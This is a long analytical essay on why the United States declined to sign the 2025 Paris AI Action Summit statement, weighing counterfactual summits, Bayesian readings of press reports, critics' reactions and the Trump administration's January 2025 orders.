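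Six of the 29 original signatories of the Bletchley Declaration, as listed by Computer Weekly, are missing from both Paris lists: the United States, the United Kingdom, Israel, Saudi Arabia, Türkiye and the Philippines.

Ó hÉigeartaigh writes that several countries involved in the Bletchley process "had refused to sign" by the end of the summit. Wildeford names the four besides the United States and Britain, but says only that they had not signed. Wildeford's wording is safer, because a government that had not signed may have rejected the text, still been considering it or taken no part in the talks.

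The other 23 original Bletchley signatories, including China, India, Japan and the EU, signed in Paris, as did New Zealand, which had joined the Bletchley Declaration later. Most of the governments that had warned of catastrophic harm in 2023 were willing to sign a statement that did not mention such harm.

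## What exactly would have been different, and how can such a claim be tested?

Both arguments about the American refusal rest on a counterfactual, a claim about what would have happened if some past fact had been different. The changed fact is usually "a safety-focused summit", but that phrase could describe several quite different meetings. "Keeping the United States in" could mean anything from getting its signature to limiting what American companies may build.

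The political scientist Levy (2015), in *Counterfactuals, Causal Inference, and Historical Analysis*, discusses an older example of the problem, some scholars' claim that the First World War would not have happened if Archduke Franz Ferdinand had survived the attack on him in June 1914. Levy points out that Austria-Hungary's response might have depended on whether the gunman missed, killed only the archduke's wife or never fired. "No war" is also vague, since it could mean no local war or no world war, and peace for that summer or for several years.

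### Four alternative summits

The smallest change would be to the summit's statement. France would still hold the same broad event with the same guests, but the Paris statement would repeat the Bletchley Declaration's warning of catastrophic harm from misuse or loss of control. It would also keep its passages on inclusion, the environment and the UN.

A thresholds meeting would be smaller and would finish the task that ministers set themselves in Seoul. The *Seoul Ministerial Statement for Advancing AI Safety, Innovation and Inclusivity* (2024) already suggested factors for judging a model's risk, including its capabilities, its safeguards, its foreseeable misuse and the setting in which people use it. The governments would turn these suggestions into an agreed list of dangerous capabilities. France and the United States had both belonged to the smaller groups of governments at Bletchley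 Park and in Seoul.

A security meeting would deal only with threats such as biological, chemical and cyber attacks. It might include loss of control as a security problem, but it would not cover jobs, culture, inclusion or the environment.

An early summit would have been a safety summit held before Trump took office on 20 January 2025, so Biden's officials would have represented the United States.

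### Four levels of cooperation

Signing a text that mentions catastrophic risk is the least demanding kind of cooperation, and a later government can ignore the text.

Continuing joint technical work takes staff and money. The model for this work is the *Seoul Statement of Intent toward International Cooperation on AI Safety Science* (2024), which the UK government published and the United States and France both supported. In the next day's ministers' text, governments also planned to share test data and collaborate on guidelines for safety testing. This work does not depend on signatures, because a government can let its experts continue without signing any declaration, or sign one and let the work lapse.

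Agreeing on thresholds would mean accepting a common definition of severe risk, though not necessarily a duty to act on it. Accepting limits would mean promising to restrict the development or release of some models. Governments have discussed such limits, but the texts they signed at Bletchley Park and in Seoul contain none. The UK government's *Chair's Summary of the AI Safety Summit 2023, Bletchley Park* (2023) records suggestions that governments should test models early in training and might, in some circumstances, presume a model dangerous until its developer proved it safe. Participants deferred these ideas to the later summits in South Korea and France.

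The table sets out what each alternative would have asked the United States to decide.

| Alternative | Signing a text on catastrophic risk | Joint technical work | Thresholds | Limits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Amended summit | Whether to sign the Bletchley warning together with the rest of the Paris statement | Nothing new | Nothing | Nothing |
| Thresholds meeting | Whether to endorse a description of severe dangers | Whether American experts would help to draft it | Whether to adopt a shared list | Nothing, unless the list came with duties |
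| Security meeting | Whether to sign a warning about attacks | Whether to test models for these dangers with allies | Perhaps a list covering misuse | Nothing |
| Early summit | Biden's government decides | Biden's government promises, Trump's decides whether to continue | Biden's government could agree, Trump's could withdraw | Nothing, unless other governments asked for more than in Seoul |

The answer can depend on which summit and which form of cooperation is meant. The Biden administration had signed both earlier declarations, so it would very probably have signed another at a summit held before Biden left office. But Trump's officials would have decided whether American experts were still testing models with foreign partners a year later. Similarly, a US refusal to sign the amended statement would not show that Washington would also have refused a security meeting.

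### The standards for a good counterfactual

Fearon (1991), in *Counterfactuals and Hypothesis Testing in Political Science*, argued that researchers who cannot run an experiment have two ways to test whether one thing caused another. They can compare real cases with and without the supposed cause, or they can imagine the same case without it. The first three summits make a poor comparison because the American president and the agenda both changed between Seoul and Paris, so the summits fit the cover argument and the symptom argument equally well.

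That leaves the imagined case, where it is easy to cheat. Levy warns of "counterfactuals of convenience", which people construct to support what they already believe. He credits Tetlock and Belkin, the editors of *Counterfactual Thought Experiments in World Politics* (1996), with the first systematic rules against this. They ask analysts to

- state clearly what changes and what is supposed to follow,
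- make sure that their assumptions are consistent with one another,
- alter as few established facts as possible,
- link cause and effect in a way that agrees with established theory,
- check that the link also agrees with established statistical findings, and
- draw predictions from the link that someone can test on real events.

The philosopher Virmajoki (2020) criticises these rules in *Squeezing Water out of Stones. On Historical Counterfactuals*, arguing that even a far-fetched change can reveal a genuine cause, and that a prediction may fail because a background assumption is wrong. But Virmajoki accepts keeping changes small as a useful working rule, since a very different past may not resemble any real case that could serve as a guide. Levy adds that international relations has few well-established laws, so analysts often have to settle for weaker generalisations and direct evidence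 about what leaders intended.

Consistency is the hardest of these standards to apply. Fearon calls it "cotenability", a term from the philosopher Nelson Goodman. It requires that the other facts in the argument could still have been true if the supposed change had happened. One theory blames the First World War on the widespread belief that attacking first would bring victory. A critic replied that if leaders had believed in defence instead, their strategic problem would also have changed, and the new problem could still have led to war.

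Fearon also rejects the common objection that a counterfactual event could never have happened. By that standard, critics cannot refute the cover argument just by saying that Macron would never have held a safety summit. They would have to show what else would have had to change for him to hold one, and how that would have affected Washington's decision. For example, if France had chosen a safety agenda only because Kamala Harris had won the election, the scenario would also include a different American government, so it would not show how Trump's would have reacted.

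Both arguments need an explicit causal link. According to the cover argument, the administration would have faced worse consequences for refusing a safety text. Anyone who makes this argument should identify who would have imposed those consequences, whether allies, companies or American voters, and why the administration would have cared. Anyone who makes the symptom argument should explain more than hostility to regulation, which would not by itself have made officials refuse a voluntary text about weapons.

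### Could France have chosen any of them?

Fearon expects specific policy decisions to make better counterfactuals than large forces such as nationalism, because leaders often had several options. A host's choice of agenda is that kind of decision. Levy adds that imagining leaders took an option is a smaller change if they had overlooked it by accident than if they had rejected it because they thought its drawbacks outweighed its benefits, since their reasons for rejecting it would also have to change.

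The amended summit passes this test most easily. France had already endorsed the warning at Bletchley Park, so its officials could have copied a few sentences from it. Bouverot's doubts about loss of control made this less likely, but the warning also covered misuse, and so did her own plans.

This alternative is weak because restoring the Bletchley Declaration's language on risk would not have removed the themes that the Americans reportedly disliked. The declaration itself, in the text published by the UK government, promises cooperation "in an inclusive manner" and mentions climate among the areas where AI could do good. If the United States had also refused the amended statement, the refusal alone would not have shown which part it objected to.

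France had a clear opportunity to hold a meeting on risk thresholds, because its minister had agreed to the plan in Seoul. But its officials could not have produced thresholds in the last two weeks before the summit. They would have had to start in the summer or autumn of 2024, working with companies and Biden's officials, and Trump's team would then have inherited a nearly finished text. This scenario changes more than the agenda, because Trump's team would have been deciding whether to reject a draft that American experts had helped write rather than a French one.

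A small meeting would also have conflicted with France's wish to involve more countries, unless it ran alongside the main event. The memo by Velasco and colleagues proposed this kind of arrangement for the summit series, with a core group working on the governance of the most capable systems and a wider group working on AI in the public interest. It also described three possible scopes for a summit: advanced AI alone, advanced AI and its opportunities, and a broader scope, which it attributed to France, that added topics not specific to advanced AI. The memo gave Seoul as a precedent for the second. France could therefore have promoted the opportunities of AI, its main political aim, without dropping frontier AI.

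The security meeting is the least realistic replacement for the whole summit. Macron wanted investors and a large international audience, and his AI commission had treated an American security measure as a tool of domination. A French government that wanted to discuss only security would have viewed American power differently, and that might have changed its relations with Washington in other ways. The security meeting is much easier to imagine as a side meeting for a few governments. In the press kit, the organisers had already promised work on cyber security and serious misuse, and the case for a security-only agenda rests on signs that Trump's officials took such threats seriously.

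The early summit would have required France to choose another date. TechRepublic's *AI Seoul Summit*, a report on the May 2024 meeting, gave February 2025 as the likely time, and the law firm Freshfields expected the summit in early 2025, so France apparently picked the date before anyone knew who would win the American election. Moving the summit to December would have been a modest change, and the safety institutes' meeting in San Francisco in November 2024 shows that Biden's officials were still active after the vote. But the International AI Safety Report, published shortly before the Paris summit, might not have been ready by then.

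An early safety summit would have changed both the date and the agenda. The Biden administration had accepted language on inclusion and sustainability in Seoul, so it would probably have signed a broad French statement in December too. The earlier date would then explain the signature, and the safety agenda would have added little. Isolating the effect of the agenda would require comparing an early safety summit with an early summit focused on opportunity.

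An early signature might not have lasted either. Levy recalls the argument that a Vietcong attack on an American base at Pleiku in 1965 caused the United States to escalate the Vietnam War. McGeorge Bundy, then a presidential adviser, remarked that "Pleikus are like streetcars", meaning that another would soon come along. Similarly, if Biden's officials had signed in December 2024, Trump's officials could still have refused to sign at the next summit or stopped the work.

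### When several causes would each have been enough

The American refusal may have been overdetermined, meaning that it had several causes, each sufficient on its own. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Counterfactual Theories of Causation* (2001) uses the standard example of a victim shot by several assassins at once, who would have died even if one of them had not fired. The references to the UN, the language on inclusion and a general dislike of international AI governance might each have been enough to make Washington refuse. If so, France could have removed the first two without gaining a signature.

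The encyclopedia distinguishes this from pre-emption, as when two assassins take aim but the second holds fire on seeing the first pull the trigger. The first assassin causes the death, even though the second would otherwise have killed the victim. Pre-emption may be closer to what happened in Paris. The statement did not mention existential risk, so any American objection to that subject played no part in the refusal to sign. If France had written a safety text, that objection might have led to a refusal anyway.

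If so, the French wording caused the refusal, as supporters of the cover argument believe, but a safety summit would still have failed, as supporters of the symptom argument believe. Showing that the Americans disliked the French text is therefore not enough to show that they would have signed a different one.

A cause can also change the chance of an event without deciding whether it happens. The encyclopedia describes a bomb with a dial that sets how likely it is to explode. If someone turns the dial up and the bomb explodes, they helped cause the explosion, even though it might have happened at the lower setting. The modest version of the cover argument, that France made leaving easier, is a claim of this kind. A safety agenda might have reduced the chance of a refusal from, say, 95% to 80%. France would then share some responsibility, but a refusal would still have been much more likely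 than not.

### Putting numbers on one report

Evidence about motives rarely settles such questions, but it can shift the odds. Fairfield and Charman (2025), in *Bayesian reasoning for qualitative replication analysis*, explain how to apply Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating a belief, to evidence such as interviews and news reports. The analyst imagines a world in which each explanation is true and asks how expected the evidence would be there. For two rival explanations A and B, the rule is

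odds of B after the evidence = odds of B before it × (probability of the evidence if B is true ÷ probability if A is true)

An example from Fairfield and Charman shows why governments' stated reasons should be treated with caution. John Howard's government in Australia resisted the Kyoto climate treaty, citing the absence of the United States. A government that feared others would free-ride would be expected to give this reason, but a pro-business government might also have used it as a convenient excuse. Fairfield and Charman therefore conclude that the episode favours the free-riding theory only weakly to moderately. American complaints about the Paris statement could also have been excuses.

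Two hypotheses could explain the American refusal. Under hypothesis A, the United States objected only to the wording on inclusion and climate. Under hypothesis B, it also objected to language on risk. The evidence is the second-hand report that Washington barred any mention of existential risk. The probabilities that follow are illustrative, because nobody has measured them.

Suppose A and B were equally likely before the report, and the report had a probability of 0.1 of appearing if A is true, since journalists sometimes get things wrong, and 0.6 if B is true. The report is six times as likely under B, so the odds become 6 to 1 in favour of B, or about 86%.

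That takes the report more or less at face value. Suppose instead that there is a 30% chance that it is uninformative, perhaps because a journalist turned a vague remark into a formal condition. A report of that sort has a probability of 0.3 under either hypothesis. The probabilities become

- under A: 0.7 × 0.1 + 0.3 × 0.3 = 0.16
- under B: 0.7 × 0.6 + 0.3 × 0.3 = 0.51

The ratio falls to about 3.2, and the probability of B to about 76%. Other assumptions move the result further.

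| Probability of B before the report | Chance that the report is uninformative | Probability of B afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0% | 86% |
| 50% | 30% | 76% |
| 50% | 50% | 69% |
| 25% | 30% | 52% |
| 75% | 30% | 91% |

Even a doubtful report is some evidence for B, but a person who began as a sceptic could reasonably end up undecided. B is also a fairly weak claim, because an objection to the phrase "existential risk" need not have covered biological attacks. A high probability for B therefore counts more against the amended summit than against the security meeting. A and B are not the only possibilities, since the administration might have refused any joint statement, whatever its wording.

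*Did Sino-American Relations Have to Deteriorate?* (Scoblic, Karvetski and Tetlock, 2021) tried something similar on a larger scale, examining supposed turning points in relations between the United States and China. It used interviews with 15 experts and the writings of many more to estimate how four schools of thought would revise their forecasts if the past had been different. Most forecasts barely moved. For instance, if Washington had pressed Taiwan harder to prepare its defences, the school most worried about China would have lowered its estimate of the chance of Chinese military aggression within ten years only from 39% to 32%. This was a pilot study of what experts believe, and the percentages were the researchers' own inferences. The results still give some reason to doubt that a decision matters greatly just because people argue about it.

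The arithmetic also makes double-counted evidence easier to spot. The European Policy Centre likewise reported an American objection to references to existential risk. Treating this as another independent report of the same strength would raise the probability of B from 76% to 91%. If the Centre relied on the same newspaper article, the probability should stay at 76%.

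## Did the French agenda make it easier for Washington to leave?

A government that refuses to sign an international text risks criticism at home and abroad, partly depending on what the text covers. According to the cover argument, France kept that risk very low for the United States by offering a broad statement that left out severe dangers, at a summit whose host was arguing for lighter rules. The Trump administration would have found it more awkward to reject a text that focused on a few severe dangers, had the backing of Britain and other allies, and continued work the United States had already agreed to.

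Many critics blamed France for the summit's failure, but that is a different claim.

### What the critics said

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, called the summit a "missed opportunity" in a statement. He wanted governments to make companies be open about their safety plans and to help measure the dangers of cyberattacks, weapons of mass destruction and autonomous AI systems, partly through outside evaluators. He asked for these security risks to be near the top of the next summit's agenda and did not mention the American refusal. Yoshua Bengio wrote on X that the scientific evidence required world leaders to take AI's risks much more seriously and that the summit had missed this chance, Axios reported.

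Before the summit opened, computer scientist Stuart Russell responded to the leaked draft by calling the failure to address catastrophic risks "negligence of an unprecedented magnitude". Transformer, which quoted him, blamed Macron for turning a safety summit into a showcase for French technology and described the final statement as empty and divisive. It also faulted France for not helping the United States and China reach agreements. In these criticisms, neither Russell nor Transformer claimed that a better text would have won an American signature.

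Max Tegmark is a physicist who heads the Future of Life Institute, the group behind the 2023 letter calling for a pause in training giant AI models. In Davies's *'Devoid of any meaning'*, a Euronews report, he complained that the summit statement ignored security threats and said that "this weakness led countries not to sign". His explanation fits Britain's stated complaint much better than the reported American ones. Jessica Galissaire of the French think tank Renaissance Numérique told Davies that texts drafted by so many countries often end in platitudes. If she is right, a safety statement negotiated by the same countries might also have been weak.

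Wildeford made the clearest causal claim, writing that the statement "fractured the international community" by focusing on the wrong issues and that the United States and Britain did not sign it as a result. But he did not say what Washington would have done if the statement had focused on the right issues.

In his RUSI commentary, Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh discussed how to win American support, but his advice to focus narrowly on security was meant for future talks. He wanted separate channels for this work and warned against steering the next summit back towards Bletchley Park's goals, arguing that a meeting that combined extreme risks with growth and inclusion would produce watered-down results. He also admitted that he and many others had underestimated how fast political priorities were changing.

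Zvi Mowshowitz, who blogs about AI at thezvi, rejected half of the cover argument. In *The Paris AI Anti-Safety Summit*, he wrote that the American delegation demanded the removal of the safety content and then refused to sign because of the language on diversity and inclusion. He was probably relying on the same Times report as Ó hÉigeartaigh, so his account does not make the American demand more certain, but it shows that a fierce critic of France could also hold Washington responsible for the missing safety content.

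None of these critics claimed that a safety-focused summit would have kept the United States in AI risk cooperation. The argument that the French agenda gave Washington cover to leave combines their complaints about the text with an assumption about American behaviour that most of them did not discuss.

### Safety advocates who wanted a refusal

Several people who cared about catastrophic AI risk were glad that the United States did not sign. According to CSIS, the Future of Life Institute had called on countries not to sign. Daniel Eth, a commentator on AI, wrote beforehand that Washington should refuse if the statement really ignored biological weapons and loss of control. Afterwards he wrote that he was proud of the United States and Britain, which had both declined. Wildeford was pleased too. The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus, in *Paris AI Summit Train Wreck*, opposed signing the draft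 because it would let governments claim that they had addressed AI's risks without doing much.

Mark MacCarthy, whose Tech Policy Press commentary welcomed the end of the safety agenda, regretted that the United States and Britain refused to sign, because he thought that by signing they could have "cemented the marginalization of speculative AI risks." So people with opposite aims agreed that American and British signatures would not have helped work on those risks and might have set it back.

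If so, the US refusal to sign is a poor measure of what AI risk cooperation lost in Paris. If the United States had signed, it would have promised to keep working on information integrity and transparency, but it would have promised nothing on the dangers these advocates worried about.

The people most likely to attack the administration for rejecting a safety text congratulated it for rejecting this one, which also gives the cover argument some support. But they may have had little influence in either case. Many of them condemned Vance's speech, while David Sacks, the White House official in charge of AI policy, called it brilliant, according to Mowshowitz.

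Connor Axiotes, another safety advocate whom Mowshowitz quotes, however, said he did not know how happy to be about the refusals, because neither government seemed to have made a stand for AI safety.

### A reason that was popular at home

The statement's language on inclusion and sustainability could have contributed to Washington's decision, or it could have been an excuse for a decision the administration would have made anyway. If it was only an excuse, France would have gained nothing by deleting it, because the administration would have found another.

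Officials with a real objection to the text would have tried to change it before it was final, while officials looking for an excuse would have had little reason to negotiate and good reason to publicize their objection afterward. Newspaper reports suggest that the Americans did ask France for changes, although the reports differ on which ones. The administration then gave no public reason for refusing to sign, and a British government spokesman said he "wasn't aware" of its reason, according to SiliconANGLE (2025).

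Nobody used the wording to justify this particular refusal, so it looks more like a cause of the refusal than an excuse for it. The evidence is thin, though. American diplomats may have made demands that they expected France to reject, and the president's supporters may have needed no justification beyond the words "inclusive" and "sustainable" in the title.

There is also little direct evidence, such as polls or Republican politicians attacking the text by name, that the wording made the refusal popular. The available evidence is praise for Vance's speech from organisations with an interest in light regulation. The R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, wrote in *Vice President JD Vance Resets the Global AI Agenda* that America must commit itself to a different path from Europe's. Richards (2025), a policy director at the U.S. Chamber of Commerce, welcomed a "much-needed paradigm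 shift" away from the focus on safety at the British and South Korean summits. Both would presumably have liked the speech just as much if Vance had given it at a safety summit.

A safety text might have given Washington the same popular reason to refuse. In *Liberal Democracies Are Retreating From AI Safety*, a Lawfare article, Kraus (2025) writes that some Republicans suspect people who talk about "AI safety" of promoting a left-wing social agenda. In April 2025, for instance, Senator Ted Cruz accused an AI policy non-profit of promoting "so-called 'safety' standards" in line with Biden-era censorship. Kraus thinks the administration may distrust any international discussion of AI risk, even if only a small part of it touches on sensitive subjects.

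His example is the G7's 2023 code of conduct for AI developers, which recommends testing models for biological threats but also touches on misinformation, diversity and climate change. In its AI Action Plan of July 2025, the Trump administration criticised "vague 'codes of conduct' that promote cultural agendas". A statement modelled on the Bletchley Declaration, which promised inclusive cooperation, would have been open to the same criticism. To avoid it, France would have had to write a text solely about severe dangers.

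### No safety promise to break

If the Paris statement had continued the Seoul ministers' work on risk thresholds, Trump's officials would have had to publicly reject something the United States had agreed to less than nine months earlier. But the statement dropped the thresholds, so Washington broke no promise on catastrophic risk by not signing, and the governments that did sign could hardly accuse the Americans of abandoning that work.

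This argument depends on whether the administration would have minded breaking such a promise. Officials who minded would have tried to honour Biden's undertakings, or at least to explain why they no longer applied. Vance did neither, and presented the break with Biden's policy as an achievement. *Vance offers an 'America First' argument on AI deregulation*, an Associated Press story published by Value the Markets, reports that he criticised the Biden administration as far too risk averse and mocked a speech that Kamala Harris had given at a summit two years earlier.

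Trump had also abandoned much firmer commitments than the Seoul ministers' statement that they "plan to collaborate". Kraus lists several from Trump's first term, when the United States left the Iran nuclear deal and the Paris climate agreement and began to leave the World Health Organization.

The United States still faced some embarrassment, even though the statement contained no safety promise. Another Associated Press story, published by Fortune (2025), called the Trump administration "the glaring outlier in a global pledge to promote responsible AI development". Readers would have assumed that Washington had refused to be responsible about AI, whatever the statement contained. A stronger text would have made that charge more accurate, but the administration had already shown that it could tolerate the criticism.

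### Britain and the missing allies

A statement focused on safety might have attracted Britain, and perhaps the other Bletchley signatories that did not sign the Paris statement, leaving the United States more isolated. That could have kept Washington in AI risk cooperation only if those governments had signed without the United States and Washington had cared about being isolated.

Britain's complaint about national security makes it plausible that it would have signed a stronger text. However, Tasioulas and colleagues attribute its refusal to alignment with Washington and an existing preference for a less precautionary approach than the EU's. A different French statement would have changed neither, though a voluntary text would not have required much precaution. In a post that Mowshowitz reproduces, Ó hÉigeartaigh wrote that Britain's only coherent policy was to avoid annoying the Americans.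 It is not known why Israel, Saudi Arabia, Türkiye and the Philippines stayed out, so nobody can say whether a safety text would have brought them back.

Adding Britain's signature to a safety-focused text might not have moved Washington, since the 60 or so signatories of the actual Paris statement put no visible pressure on the United States. Axios reported that the American and British refusals to sign "did little to dim enthusiasm" at the summit. According to CSIS, Vance left without hearing von der Leyen, who spoke straight after him.

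Those who argue that the French agenda gave Washington cover to leave can answer that the number of signatures is a poor measure of the pressure it faced. Few governments would press the United States hard to endorse a vague statement about inclusive AI, and China's signature may even have made refusing easier. A few close allies privately asking for something specific, such as joint work on the risk of biological weapons, could have had more influence.

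That is possible, but Washington was already putting pressure on its allies. That February, Trump signed an order outlining plans to use tariffs against foreign measures that harmed American companies, such as taxes on digital services. Kraus suggests that leaders hoping to calm relations with Trump may have hesitated to push for AI policies that departed from his priorities. A united front would have needed governments willing to argue with Washington about AI while also worrying about trade.

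### A host who shared Vance's optimism

At a summit devoted to catastrophic risk, Vance's speech would have attacked the meeting's purpose. In Paris he followed a host who was promoting investment and an organiser who had dismissed the risk of losing control of AI. If this made his position look ordinary, others' descriptions of him should reflect that.

Some accounts describe the French agenda as close to Washington's own. CSIS wrote that the Trump administration "clearly agrees" with Macron's shift away from rights and risks and towards opportunity, limited regulation and investment. CBS News' *Vance warns EU against AI overregulation at summit in Paris* described the vice president as echoing Macron's own push for the EU to deregulate. OpenAI executives told Axios that in private meetings government leaders were more interested in getting data centres built than in discussing safety.

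Vance may have acknowledged this help himself, but sources differ on his wording. CBS quotes him as saying "I'd like to see" a "deregulatory flavor" in the conference's discussions, which expresses a wish. Roll Call's transcript has "I like to see", and Mowshowitz quotes him as saying "I appreciate seeing". Either of those versions would mean Vance was pleased that the mood in Paris was already deregulatory.

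Kraus traces the French mood back to 2023, before Trump's victory, so it can count as a separate cause. Late that year France joined Germany and Italy in opposing EU rules for general-purpose AI models, about 18 months after France had proposed such rules. Cédric O, a former French digital minister who had co-founded Mistral, was warning that the AI Act could kill the company.

However, Vance did not need the French agenda to find support in Washington. Internet Governance Project's *So Much for Global Governance of AI* (2025) reports the same change of attitude at a smaller conference for the Washington policy community, where the people most afraid of AI had lost their influence and younger staff were realising that it was not an immediate extinction threat.

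A more cautious host might even have helped Vance at home. R Street praised him for setting America apart from Europe, and the contrast would have been sharper if Macron had spent the previous day warning about biological weapons. The French agenda probably softened the reaction to Vance abroad, but there is little reason to think it changed what the administration could do without political damage at home.

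### The abandoned work on thresholds

The last part of the argument that the French agenda gave Washington cover to leave relies on inertia rather than embarrassment. A new statement needs approval from senior officials, but a technical project already under way can continue until somebody decides to stop it. If American experts had been drafting risk thresholds with foreign colleagues in January 2025, Trump's team would have had to cancel the work or let it continue. The French summit dropped the subject, so nobody in Washington had to make that choice.

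The timing makes this more plausible than an appeal to American promises. Amit Elazari, who heads the policy intelligence company OpenPolicy and attended the summit, told CyberScoop that the administration's hesitation to sign international agreements was unsurprising while it was still working out its own policy. A government in that position had good reason to put off signing anything, including a safety text, but less reason to end expert work whose results it could reject later.

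The companies' half of the Seoul programme shows that a deadline could still produce results. Wildeford welcomed new safety frameworks from Meta, Amazon, Microsoft and xAI in the run-up to Paris, though Mistral had not published the one it had promised. The new frameworks set the danger line in different places, on Mowshowitz's account:

- Microsoft applies its framework to any model trained with more than 10^26 computing operations, and treats autonomy as a high risk once a model can do several days' worth of a person's general work unaided.
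- Amazon's threshold for automated research is an AI that could replace human researchers and fully automate the development of dangerous frontier models.
- xAI's draft names the tests it will use for dangerous knowledge, but not the scores that would trigger safeguards.

Governments could have compared these definitions and worked towards a common one. Wildeford thought this was the purpose of summits, since companies needed to hear which outcomes governments wanted, and most of the voluntary commitments still lacked clear thresholds.

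But inertia can only keep a project going if it has already started, and neither the surviving drafts of the Paris statement nor the accounts of the summit mention any thresholds that governments had begun to write. The closest work was the safety institutes' plan for more joint testing before Paris, which concerned methods rather than thresholds. The other governments that had agreed to the Seoul plan could also have pursued it without France, and the United States chaired the network of institutes. France's lack of interest is therefore probably not the only reason the work stalled.

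Campaigners later took up the idea of agreed limits outside the summit series. In September 2025, during the UN General Assembly, Global Call for AI Red Lines' *Former Heads of State, Nobel Laureates, and Thought Leaders Urge International Agreement* (2025) called on governments to agree on "do-not-cross" limits for AI by the end of 2026. The campaigners wanted binding international rules, far more than the Seoul ministers had planned. They also took their appeal to the UN, which American negotiators had reportedly not wanted the Paris statement to mention.

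## Had Washington ruled out a safety agreement before the summit opened?

In December 2023, five months before ministers in Seoul agreed to work on risk thresholds, Trump promised to cancel Biden's executive order on AI. Supporters of the symptom argument believe, based on facts like this, that the new administration had settled its course before its diplomats saw a French draft.

An analysis on the news site Worldcrunch comes closest to stating the argument outright: "the problem isn't the language — it's the worldview". It groups the refusal with other American breaks with international bodies, including sanctions on judges of the International Criminal Court and a boycott of the UN Human Rights Council. Others reached similar conclusions from Vance's speech. Nover (2025), in *JD Vance preaches innovation above all*, thought the vice president had put innovation above regulation and "international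 accords". The Daily Signal (2025), a conservative news site, read his message to Europe as a call to give up a "regressive overemphasis on AI safety". The R Street Institute, which liked the speech, concluded that the US government wanted no part of the efforts at earlier summits to slow AI down.

These writers were explaining why Washington had refused a broad text, and none of them considered how it would have treated a short one on a few severe dangers. The argument that no safety summit could have worked therefore depends on what Trump and his officials had already done by 10 February.

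### The record up to the summit

- In December 2023 Trump told a rally in Iowa that he would cancel Biden's order "on Day One" and ban the use of AI to censor Americans, as The Washington Times (2024) recalled after the election.
- On 8 July 2024 the Republican Party (2024) put the promise in its election platform. It called the order "dangerous", complained that it imposed "Radical Leftwing ideas", and offered AI development "rooted in Free Speech and Human Flourishing" instead. Later that month Fortune (2024) reported that Vance's views on AI owed something to his ties with Silicon Valley figures who wanted less regulation.
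- On 20 January 2025, his first day back in office, Trump revoked the order. It was one of 78 items in the White House's *Initial Rescissions of Harmful Executive Orders and Actions* (2025), between an order on Covid vaccination for federal workers and one on sanctions in the West Bank.
- The same day he started the American withdrawal from the Paris climate agreement, in the White House's *Putting America First in International Environmental Agreements* (2025), and from the World Health Organization, in the White House's *Withdrawing the United States From the World Health Organization* (2025).
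- On 23 January he signed the White House's *Removing Barriers to American Leadership in Artificial Intelligence* (2025), which made "global AI dominance" the aim of US policy and gave his advisers 180 days to write an action plan.
- On 7 February journalists learned that nobody from the American safety institute would travel to Paris, according to Reuters' *Trump's Paris AI summit delegation to not include AI Safety Institute staff* (2025).

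The administration had not yet formally refused anything. The Cyprus Mail reported that, a few days before the summit, people involved in it said a statement was still under negotiation and that it would be a big achievement if both the United States and China signed it.

### What the January orders leave open

Supporters of the symptom argument can argue from this record that Washington would have refused a safety text too. Trump and his party wanted to abolish Biden's safety order and distrusted international commitments in general. The administration then went to Paris without the officials who had worked on AI safety with other governments.

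The orders on AI support only part of that reasoning, because they concern American rules for American companies. In a fact sheet on the order of 23 January, *President Donald J. Trump Takes Action to Enhance America's AI Leadership* (2025), the White House accused Biden of "onerous and unnecessary government control" over AI development. That is an objection to compulsory rules, and the Bletchley and Seoul texts were voluntary. Neither the platform's passage on AI nor the January order mentions those texts, the safety institute or joint work with other governments.

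Trump was also more careful with security policy than with the rest of Biden's record. He revoked 78 of Biden's actions on 20 January, but asked only for a review of Biden's national security memoranda, with recommendations due in 45 days. He told his advisers to review everything agencies had done under Biden's AI order and to suspend, revise or rescind whatever stood in the way of American dominance. The safety institute's work might have failed that test, but the institute still existed when the summit opened.

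The withdrawals of 20 January are better evidence of the administration's attitude to foreign commitments. In the climate order, Trump promised to put American interests first in negotiating any international agreement "with the potential to damage or stifle the American economy". An agreement to restrict the development of AI models would plainly have fit that description. A declaration containing no demands on companies would have fit it less clearly, though officials who thought Biden's reporting rules were stifling might have seen it as a first step towards new rules.

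The order on the World Health Organization is the closest parallel to a safety text. It required the secretary of state to stop negotiating the organisation's pandemic agreement. On its first day, then, the administration withdrew from talks on a danger as severe as most of those that governments discussed at Bletchley Park. This counts against the cover argument, which assumes that Washington would have found such a withdrawal awkward.

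However, Trump's stated complaints were about the organisation's handling of Covid-19, its lack of independence from member states, and American dues that he considered far too high beside China's. In the same order he called for new structures to "fortify biosecurity" and told officials to find trustworthy partners, at home and abroad, to take over the organisation's necessary work. He rejected the forum but still wanted protection from biological threats. The order is therefore strong evidence that he would have rejected a text negotiated by about a hundred countries, including China, but much weaker evidence that he would have rejected a meeting of a few allies on biological attacks.

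### A government without a policy

When the summit opened, the administration was three weeks old and had not yet written its AI policy. Its action plan was not due until 22 July. Eric Gastfriend, who ran the non-profit Americans for Responsible Innovation, called the January order "a placeholder" until the administration had a full strategy, Fortune (2025) reported. Vance told the Paris audience, "We're developing an AI action plan," and added that it would avoid "an overly precautionary regulatory regime", according to Roll Call.

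The lack of a plan weakens the claim that Washington had ruled out a safety agreement, since officials cannot easily rule out what they have not yet discussed. It does not make an American signature in February much more likely, because it was also a reason to put off signing anything. A safety-focused summit would probably have failed to get a signature that month, but Washington might only have been postponing a decision. Supporters of the symptom argument treat its position as a settled rejection, which the January documents do not show.

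Gastfriend also said that agencies had frozen their work on Biden's AI policies as soon as Trump repealed the order on 20 January. That weakens the idea that inertia would have kept joint work on risk thresholds going. If Gastfriend was right, this work might well have stopped with the rest, without any official specifically deciding to end it.

### The delegation

Two people familiar with Washington's plans and a third briefed on them told Reuters that the administration had cancelled the trips of the safety institute's representatives and scrapped plans for other officials from the Commerce and Homeland Security departments to attend. A spokesperson for the White House science office confirmed that Lynne Parker, its principal deputy director, and Sriram Krishnan, its senior adviser on AI, would go with Vance.

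The Americans had removed the people who knew how to test a model and kept those who worked on the president's technology policy, but this does not prove that they had no intention of discussing safety. Stanford HAI's *AI Action Summit in Paris Highlights A Shifting Policy Landscape* (2025) reports that Fei-Fei Li, a Stanford computer scientist who gave the summit's opening keynote, heard Parker speak at the American embassy about the country's opportunity in AI. Riana Pfefferkorn, a Stanford policy fellow, said people at the side events were asking whether the United States would keep its leading role among the safety institutes.

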